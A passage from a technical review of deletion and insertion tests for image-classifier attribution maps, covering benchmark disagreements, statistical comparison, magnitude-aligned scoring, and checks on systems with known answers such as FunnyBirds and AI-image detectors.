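Saturated probabilities can also cause a departure that looks like redundancy. For example, a two-class network might have a logit margin of 8 on the full picture that falls by 3 as each of four regions is removed, ending at −4. The margin is additive, but the probabilities are 0.9997, 0.993, 0.881, 0.269 and 0.018. The deletion and insertion areas are each 0.663, so they add up to 1.33, while the end outputs add up to 1.02. The departure disappears when the calculation is repeated with logits.

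A network's response to off-manifold images can look like the effect of regions acting jointly. If its confidence drops whenever an image has many gaps, the output will be low in the middle of both the deletion and insertion runs, whichever regions are missing.

The third possibility is that the tests used different replacements, such as grey for deletion and a blur for insertion. In the additive four-region example, map P's deletion score with zeros and its insertion score with ones add up to 1.17, which matches neither replacement's correct total. Hama and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which deletion uses an adversarial image that differs from the original in only a few pixels. Deletion then correctly shows that changing a few pixels is enough to change the class, while insertion from a blur may also correctly show that building up the class takes many.

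### When the two scores pick different winners

The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* include a sharp reversal. These are five of the eleven methods, with the two scores added up in the last column:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.795 |
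| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.647 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 | 0.375 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.317 |
| Random Direction IG | 0.149 | 0.082 | 0.231 |

Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all eleven methods but the worst deletion score, about twice that of Random Direction IG, which integrates along random directions and serves as the benchmark's lower bound. Guided IG, a version of Integrated Gradients that adapts its path to the gradients, has the best deletion score but a modest insertion score.

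Kowsar and colleagues see a similar split on a transformer, ViT-Base. They attribute it to the coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps, which restore confidence quickly but include a lot of irrelevant area. That explains why Grad-CAM might do poorly on deletion, but not why it does worse than the lower bound.

The totals of the deletion and insertion scores suggest another explanation. All the methods ran on the same pictures, so their totals would be equal if the network were additive and both tests used the same replacement for missing pixels. Instead, the totals range from 0.231 to 0.795. Gradient maps are usually speckled, so removing their top pixels leaves holes throughout the picture, and restoring only those pixels leaves it just as broken up. The output is low both times, which is good for the deletion score and bad for the insertion score. Grad-CAM marks solid areas, so restoring its top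 pixels brings back an intact piece of the object, and removing them leaves the surroundings intact.

If this is right, much of the reversal comes from the texture of the maps rather than from how well they rank the evidence. An experimenter could check this by removing patches of the same size for every map and using the same replacement in both tests. The transformer's results are at least consistent with this explanation. Grad-CAM has the best insertion score on the transformer (0.525) and the fourth-best deletion score (0.138, better than the lower bound's 0.169), as one would expect if the transformer is less sensitive to holes.

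The benchmark also combines six measures into an average rank, but the average doesn't resolve the disagreement. Two of the six, PIC and AIC, have identical values in every row of the supplement's ImageNet table, although one is meant to measure confidence and the other correctness. The average rank therefore probably counts one measure twice.

### What the curve shows and the area hides

These four invented deletion curves all have an area of 0.4:

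| Curve | Intact | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rise at the start | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Late collapse | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Recovery near the end | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the second curve, removing the highest-ranked quarter of the picture raised the output. Either those regions counted against the class and the map ranked them wrongly, or the replacement added evidence for the class. In the third curve, the lowest-ranked quarter alone was enough to produce half of the original output. The map may have ranked an important region last, or the picture may contain a second copy of the evidence. The fourth curve is the most suspicious because the output is higher with three-quarters of the picture removed than with the whole picture. The altered pictures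 should show whether the remaining pixels or the outline of the hole resemble the class.

Some normalisations hide these patterns or even reward them. Gomez and colleagues divide each curve by its highest value. The area under the steady decline then becomes 0.5 and the area under the second curve becomes 0.42, so the second map gets a better score because the output rose at the wrong moment. Other measures make the curve monotonic before computing the area, which removes the rise.

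Saturation flattens the probability curve near both 1 and 0, so evidence lost while the probability is near 1 barely shows. Once the probability is near 0, the order of the remaining regions no longer affects the score, so a good deletion score may depend on only the first tenth of the ranking. Plotting the logit curve next to the probability curve shows whether the evidence was still changing where the probability was flat.

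Edin and colleagues point out a related effect in long texts, where most words are irrelevant and so most steps don't change the model's output. Averaging over those steps brings the scores of different methods closer together. A small gap between two methods can therefore mean either that they rank the few important words almost equally well, or that hundreds of unimportant words diluted a large difference.

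### From one picture to an average

Scores vary far more between pictures than between methods. In the 2026 benchmark, Integrated Gradients had an average deletion score of 0.055 on ResNet-50, with a spread of 0.06 across pictures. We can compare two methods picture by picture because both ran on the same pictures. Checking whether their spreads overlap would make nearly every difference look doubtful.

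Suppose map P scores 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.42 on five pictures, and map Q scores 0.07, 0.13, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.45. The averages are 0.22 and 0.242, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.15. But P is better on every picture. The differences average 0.022 with a standard deviation $s_d$ of only 0.008. For a large number of pictures $m$, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference $\bar d$ is

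$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt m}$$

With only five pictures, the multiplier is 2.78 and the interval runs from 0.012 to 0.032. The pictures are the independent units, so counting the steps of each curve as separate observations would make the interval far too narrow.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) gives a good example of such a comparison, although its scores measure overlap with outlines of skin lesions rather than deletion. Aksoy compared seven methods in pairs on the same 500 images with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the paired differences. Seven methods make 21 pairs, so about one comparison would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds, starting at 0.05/21 for the smallest p-value. Most differences remained significant after the correction,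 but the difference between Grad-CAM (0.115) and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients (0.117) was not significant.

In the 2018 results for RISE, its lead over LIME on VGG16 deletion was 0.0034, little more than the standard deviation of 0.0025 between runs. If Petsiuk and colleagues used all 50,000 validation pictures, the choice of pictures adds very little error. With a standard deviation of 0.1 between pictures, the standard error of the average score is about 0.0004.

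The scores vary more between runs than they could if each of the 50,000 pictures had its own random masks. The errors would then mostly cancel, and a standard deviation of 0.0025 in the average score would require one of about 0.56 per picture, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. The pictures probably shared one set of masks, or the test used far fewer than 50,000 pictures. If the pictures shared masks, making the comparison more precise would require more runs with new masks, not more pictures.

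A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the starting probability is about 0.8, delaying the whole deletion curve by 0.4% of the picture, or about 200 of its 50,176 pixels, adds roughly 0.0034 to the area under it. A lead like RISE's is about that size.

The attribution method with the best average score may still be the wrong choice for a particular picture. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, measured how consistently each score ranked three methods across 5,000 pictures, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For ResNet101 on ImageNet, the coefficient was 0.479 for insertion and 0.378 for deletion. On aerial photographs, it was 0.015 for insertion and 0.181 for deletion.

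### Measures that use the sizes of the scores

Gomez and colleagues propose three measures to supplement the usual deletion and insertion scores. Sparsity is the map's highest score divided by its mean, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. It describes how concentrated the map is and doesn't involve the network. Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation compare each region's attribution score with the change in output at the step that removes or restores that region.

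For six attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on bird images, the Deletion Correlation was between 0.31 and 0.57, but the Insertion Correlation was between −0.12 and −0.04, so the attribution scores were almost unrelated to the changes in the model's output during insertion. Perhaps restoring the first regions of a blurred picture has little effect until enough of the others are back.

Gomez and colleagues call a map calibrated if a region with twice the score has twice the effect. Their correlations don't fully test this, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. For example, adding 100 turns scores of 2 and 1 into 102 and 101, so the first is no longer twice the second.

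Walker and colleagues designed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) to detect such changes. At each step of an insertion test, they compare the model response $M_k$, which is the output rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of the map's total score restored so far:

$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|a_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution score of the $i$-th region in the map's order. The insertion version of MAS is the area under $M_k-|M_k-R_k|$, so a map scores lower wherever its share of the attribution score is above or below the output. The deletion version adds $|M_k-R_k|$ instead of subtracting it, because lower deletion scores are better.

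In their example, a picture of a warplane, a map from a variant of Integrated Gradients scores 0.992 on ordinary insertion and a Guided Backprop map 0.975. The first map has more noise, so its penalty is larger (0.183 against 0.067) and its MAS score is lower (0.809 against 0.908). Walker and colleagues regard the new order as correct because the Guided Backprop map is sharper, but a sharp map can still describe the network poorly. Kowsar and colleagues mention earlier findings that Guided Backprop's altered backward pass can produce maps that don't reflect what the network has learned.

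MAS also ranked the methods more consistently from image to image, with a coefficient of 0.678 for deletion, compared with 0.378 for the ordinary score. Part of this improvement could come from the maps alone, because if one method always produces noisy maps, a penalty for noise will rank it last on every image, whatever the network does.

Requiring each score to be proportional to the change in output also assumes that the effects add up. In the picture with two goldfish, a map that gives each fish half the credit gets a MAS insertion score of 0.5. A map that gives all the credit to one fish gets 0.75, because restoring that fish is enough to bring back the whole output. When a network has redundant evidence, MAS can therefore favour the less complete map.

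### Methods trained on the test

Zhou and Shah argue that if a good score defines a good map, it makes sense to optimise the score directly instead of using a method such as LIME, because a search can find a better order. They consider the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In their experiments, the searched maps also did well on average on several other measures, and Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence that the search had exploited quirks of the classifier.

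Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to pictures in *Learn to Rank* by training a second network, AHA, to produce an attribution map in a single pass. The loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score. Sorting has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation during training. They warn that optimising single pixels could exploit weaknesses of the tested network, so they rank whole squares from a grid whose size and position change at random, and penalise isolated peaks. AHA can also take a few extra training steps on the picture it is explaining.

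The table compares AHA with TIS, which removes random sets of patches from a transformer's input. The tested network is ViT-B/16, and the deletion and insertion scores are averages over black, grey and blurred replacements. The last column gives the average fall in confidence after multiplying the picture by the map, a measure that was not part of AHA's training.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
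|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 15.9% |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 12.5% |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 11.2% |

With the extra steps, AHA scores best on both tests it was trained for, but TIS scores best on the third. The refined AHA also had the smallest average drop on a second transformer, ViT-B/32, so the training helps with more than its own targets. Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on MAS, on ROAD and in a comparison with object outlines. MAS and ROAD closely resemble the tests used in training, so gains on them add less evidence than gains on two independent tests would.

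AHA's deletion score still accurately records how the network responded to the altered pictures, but it is no longer an independent check. When a gradient-based method does well on deletion, two different procedures have identified the same regions as important, whereas a good score for AHA mainly shows that its training worked. EQO, which optimised only the insertion score, reached very high values by creating patterns that the network never used in its original prediction. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that both deletion and insertion scores are proxies for explanation quality. A stronger check on AHA would use replacements and region shapes that were not used in its training.

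Zhou and Shah add that for every attribution method, someone can construct a measure that ranks it first, such as similarity to that method's own maps. A top score therefore supports a method only to the extent that there are independent reasons to trust the measure. Optimised orders are still useful as a ceiling for other methods, as Edin and colleagues use them.

### What to report with a score

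A reader can interpret a deletion or insertion score if the paper states the following:

1. The network, the class whose output the test follows, and whether that output is a logit or a probability. If the test left out misclassified pictures, the paper should give their number.
2. The exact replacement for each test, including the width of any blur, and whether the code applies it before or after preprocessing.
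3. The size and shape of the regions, the number of steps and the point at which the test stops.
4. How the code handles negative attribution scores and ties.
5. The average output on the intact pictures and on the fully replaced ones, with the formula for any normalisation.
6. The scores of random orders under the same settings. A comparison between networks also needs the best and worst orders that a search can find.
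7. The average curves, together with the share of pictures on which the output rose well above its starting value during deletion.
8. The number of pictures, the paired differences between methods with confidence intervals, and the number of comparisons. Methods that use random masks or training also need repeated runs.
9. Whether any method used the test's replacement to make its maps, or optimised the score itself.

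## Checking the tests on systems whose workings are known

Careful reporting makes a deletion score easier to interpret, but it can't show that the test gives the right answer. To check that, researchers have run perturbation tests on systems they already understand, at least in part.

### Transistors and video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would explain a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip from an early Atari games console, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay switched on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

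| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is probably off by one.

Each test is a valid intervention because the simulation has no randomness and the researchers changed a single component of the system itself. If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong from starting, then Donkey Kong does need that transistor to start. But Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for a game. Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use.

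Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from one column to the next when the chip adds two binary numbers. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three tested programs that needs that carry before its first frame, it is the only one that fails when the transistor is removed. Someone who called it the Donkey Kong transistor would wrongly expect every other program to run without it. A description of the transistor's function also has to predict what happens to programs the experiment didn't test.

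The result also depends on the details of the test. The test ends at the first frame, so a transistor that a game needs only on its second level would count as unnecessary. Forcing transistors off instead of on might give a different list, just as blacking out part of a picture can give a different result from blurring it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of addition, while they disabled transistors.

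A deletion test would barely distinguish a good ranking of the transistors from a random one. At least 1,560 transistors are each essential to Donkey Kong, so a random order reaches one of them after about two removals on average. The output then drops to zero, giving an almost perfect deletion score of about 0.0005. The chip is an extreme version of the horse and cart. Insertion would be more informative, because the game can't start until every essential transistor works again.

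### Birds with removable parts

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built 50 artificial bird species by combining computer-generated beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. To remove a part, they render the scene again without it, so the body and background behind it appear normally instead of the hole that deletion would leave in a photograph. They also removed parts at random from half of the training pictures, so that incomplete birds would fall within the training distribution. When an incomplete bird fit several species, they counted all of them as equally correct during training.

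The dataset supplies two kinds of reference answer. The first comes from its design, since the researchers know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species. A network that classifies a bird correctly must use at least one of these sets, but it could be any of them. Suppose the beak and tail together are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet. A map that highlights the beak and tail then gets a perfect score on this check even if the network used only the wings and feet.

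For the second reference answer, Hesse and colleagues remove each part in turn and measure the fall in the logit. They compute the rank correlation $\rho$ between these falls and the parts' attribution scores, then convert it to a correctness score of $(1+\rho)/2$, so 0.5 means no rank correlation. The table shows this score for four attribution methods on three networks.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
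|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Hesse and colleagues name Integrated Gradients as the best general-purpose method on average, but that average also includes whether a map covers all the relevant parts and whether it changes with the class. On correctness alone, RISE has the highest average of the four. The order on ResNet-50 is uncertain because Integrated Gradients leads RISE by 0.03 there, and the Integrated Gradients score changed by 0.022 when they retrained the network and by 0.032 when they used a larger test set.

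This reference answer is still an occlusion result, although a much cleaner one. It measures each part's effect while the other four are present, so it misses parts that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simplified model in which each part acts separately.

The score also depends on how the experimenter converts a map into five numbers. For most methods, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part, which favors large parts. For ProtoPNet, a network that compares patches of a picture with stored examples, they used bounding boxes instead of a detailed map. ProtoPNet's correctness score was 0.24, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found that the scores changed when they replaced the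 boxes with ProtoPNet's similarity maps, which they consider closer to how the network works. The original score therefore depends partly on the use of boxes, and not only on the quality of ProtoPNet's explanations.

### One missing patch in a real photograph

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, adapted the single-removal test to ImageNet:

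1. Divide each picture into 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune the network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with one random patch replaced by zeros, in equal numbers.
3. Replace each patch of a test picture in turn and record the fall in the logit of the true class.
4. Add up the map's attribution scores inside each patch.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 sums, and average it over the test pictures.

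The result is called the in-domain single-deletion score. Because the patch is chosen at random, the hole can't reveal the class, and one fine-tuned network can be used to test every attribution method. Each test picture also has the same number of holes as each training picture. F-Fidelity also trains on random holes, but it removes many regions at once.

They compared this score with scores from the same test on the original network, from ordinary step-by-step deletion, and from single removal on FunnyBirds. Higher is better in every column, and all results are for ResNet-50.

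| Method | Ordinary deletion | Single deletion, original network | Single deletion, fine-tuned network | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Integrated Gradients, random reference | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Plain gradient | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.517 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |

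Ordinary deletion ranks both versions of Integrated Gradients near the bottom, while the two tests with familiar removals, the fine-tuned test and FunnyBirds, each rank one of them first. Across all 19 methods with published scores in every column, the rank correlation is only about 0.37 between ordinary deletion and the fine-tuned test, about 0.38 between ordinary deletion and FunnyBirds, and about 0.67 between the fine-tuned test and FunnyBirds.

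Unfamiliar grey patches may not be the main cause of the disagreement. Hesse and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between single-deletion results before and after fine-tuning, so making one patch familiar changed the ranking only moderately. On the original network, ordinary deletion and single deletion have a correlation of about 0.64. Much of the disagreement therefore appears without fine-tuning, when the test removes patches cumulatively instead of one at a time. Cumulative removal also produces much stranger images, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of removing patches together from the effect of unfamiliar images.

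Cumulative removal also affects whether keeping the sign of the attribution scores helps. Absolute values did better under ordinary deletion, but when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every removal, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input improved and became the best methods. They suggest that the sign matters most when the altered image is still close to the one the map describes.

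The single-deletion ranking barely changed with the choice of replacement. The ranking from fine-tuning and testing with random values had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for zeros, and the ranking from a strong blur had a correlation of 0.96. Deletion rankings were much less stable in Picard and colleagues' experiments, though those networks were not trained on the replacements.

BagNet-33 is close to a positive control. It adds up evidence from small overlapping patches, so its own map shows what each patch contributed. That map scored 0.797, against 0.255 for the best general-purpose method on ResNet-50. A low score would have cast doubt on the test. Even a perfect map might not score 1, because a grey patch can also contribute evidence and BagNet's small patches overlap the borders of the 16 large ones.

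The low scores on ResNet-50 are harder to interpret. The maps may be poor, or the network may combine patches in ways that 16 separate numbers can't describe. Scores fell as Hesse and colleagues made the networks deeper, and either explanation fits that result. As with F-Fidelity, the network being tested is a fine-tuned copy that may use different evidence from the original. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original and VGG-16, so the copy is at least similar to the original.

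### Heat maps for detectors of AI-generated images

Online shops approve refunds partly based on customers' photographs, which people can now fake with image generators. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained a detector for such fakes and asked whether a heat map could serve as evidence for its verdict. They had 368 edited photographs, each with the original background and a mask of the region the editing tool was asked to change. They could therefore compare whether a map marks the edit with whether it marks what the detector responded to, two questions that people often treat as the same.

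Their intervention test works as follows:

1. Rank the cells of a grid by their attribution scores.
2. Blur the highest-ranked 15% of the cells and record the detector's output, then continue to 30%, 45%, 60%, 80% and 100%.
3. Average the fall in the output and subtract the average fall for a random map of the same picture.
4. Resample the pictures 2,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval, and accept a method only if the whole interval is above zero.

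They ran it on 200 of the edited photographs and on 60 wholly generated pictures. Two further controls, a blob in the centre of the picture and an edge map, also ignore the detector. They compared 17 maps, including these two controls, with the random one. Of the 17, 12 passed on the edited photographs and 8 on the generated pictures.

The table gives each map's advantage over the random map on edited pictures, and a measure of how well each map ranks edited pixels above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this measure, and the random map scored 0.170.

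| Map | Advantage in the intervention test | Match with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Region ensemble (their own method) | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Pooling decomposition (also theirs) | 0.045 | 0.138 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.037 (interval includes zero) | 0.462 |

The central blob matches the edits about as well as the best map does, because large edits tend to cover the centre, but it fails the intervention test. Pooling decomposition passes that test but matches the edits worse than random values do. How well a map matches the edits is therefore poor evidence for or against its faithfulness.

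Kuturin and colleagues found that the ranking also depends on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one on that version. Changing the replacement from blur to the mean colour there also reversed the sign of their region-based methods' advantage. They didn't repeat this check on the final detector, so the 12 passes apply only to blur. Blur may also favour the sliding patch, which uses blur to make its map.

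### Why the detector may not have used the edit

The mask shows where someone requested an edit, which may differ from where the pixels changed. Kuturin and colleagues found that for edits made with GPT Image 2, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for two other tools. The final detector classified only 75 of the 200 edited photographs as fake. For the other 125, the map explains a "real" classification, so there is little reason to expect it to mark the edit.

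A detector can also correctly call an edited picture fake without using the edit. Many editing tools compress the whole picture into a code and then decode it, which slightly changes the fine detail everywhere. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether detectors rely on this change by restoring the original pixels outside the edited region. One detector's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 55.4%, and two commercial services fell from above 90% to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

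They then varied the generated content and the processed background separately. When real photographs went through the compression and decoding step with no edit, the first detector classified 91% of them as fake. Replacing all the generated pixels with real content changed the share of pictures it classified as fake by only about one percentage point. A faithful map for this detector would mark the background, which would count as an error when scored against the edit mask.

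These experiments establish the answer by intervening on the detector, which is safer than assuming it used the region the editor changed. Generated content is a poor replacement here because, as Kuturin and colleagues point out, filling a region with a diffusion model would add the kind of trace the detector responds to. The original picture in each pair provides a better replacement, because the experimenter can paste its pixels back into the edited region and see whether the "fake" output falls.

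### Do the scores agree with themselves?

When nobody knows the right answer, it is still possible to check a test for consistency. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed this approach from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether different raters agree. They treated each picture as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

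$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable.

One study compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on a small network, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It used three measures: the average fall in output when the most relevant pixels were removed first, the average fall when the least relevant were removed first, and a correlation between pixels' attribution scores and the effects of removing them one at a time.

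| Test | Alpha, mean colour | Alpha, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.04 | 0.09 |

These figures leave out the edge detector. Including it raised the highest value to 0.48, still well below 0.65. As in Walker and colleagues' comparison, the best method on average may do badly on a given picture. Low agreement doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, since methods of similar quality would often swap ranks and the best method may really differ between pictures.

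The edge detector's result was a clearer failure of the test. The detector ignores the network, yet it got the best score when the test removed the least relevant pixels first. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge map ranks large areas of even colour as least relevant, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Gradient times input scored worst on this test, but best when the test removed the most relevant pixels first and used the same replacement.

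The scores also disagreed about individual maps. With a good map, the prediction should fall a lot when the most relevant pixels are removed first and only a little when the least relevant are removed first, so the two falls should be negatively correlated across pictures. The reported correlations were all positive, from 0.11 to 0.77. One possible reason is that some pictures lose their prediction easily whatever the removal order, which would make both falls larger. The scores would then partly measure how fragile the picture is.

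Later work has used the same approach. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) adopts Krippendorff's alpha and proposes changes to how the network is trained, to make the rankings more consistent. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the original checks and notes that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be valid. For example, a test that always ranked the map with the most edges first would have perfect agreement but would not measure how well a map explains the network.

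### How far a known answer carries

One clear failure on a known system is enough to show that a test can mislead. The edge detector's win shows that a good score doesn't always mean that a map reflects the network. A success supports a narrower conclusion. BagNet's high score shows that single deletion can identify a correct map when a network adds up evidence from small patches, but it doesn't show whether the test works when a network combines distant parts of a picture.

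Systems with known answers tend to be simpler than the networks people want to explain. Tomsett and colleagues tried to make correct maps by generating pictures from fixed rules, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't match what they found on more complex ones. FunnyBirds has five parts to rank, while an ImageNet picture has 50,176 pixels and no agreed list of parts. Training on incomplete birds probably also leads the network to use every part, so it may rely less on any single feature than an ordinary classifier does.

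The best settings on one benchmark may not be the best on another. Integrated Gradients did better with a zero reference on the artificial images of FunnyBirds, but with a random reference on ImageNet photographs. Both tests used a ResNet-50 trained on incomplete pictures.

The most relevant known answer comes from the network under study. A researcher can vary one suspected cue at a time, as Nebioglu and colleagues did with the background and the generated content, and see which change affects the output. The deletion test should then give a better score to a map that marks that cue than to one that doesn't. If it fails this check, its ranking of maps for the same network's other images deserves little trust. Passing supports the test only for the cue the researcher varied, and a large network may use many others.
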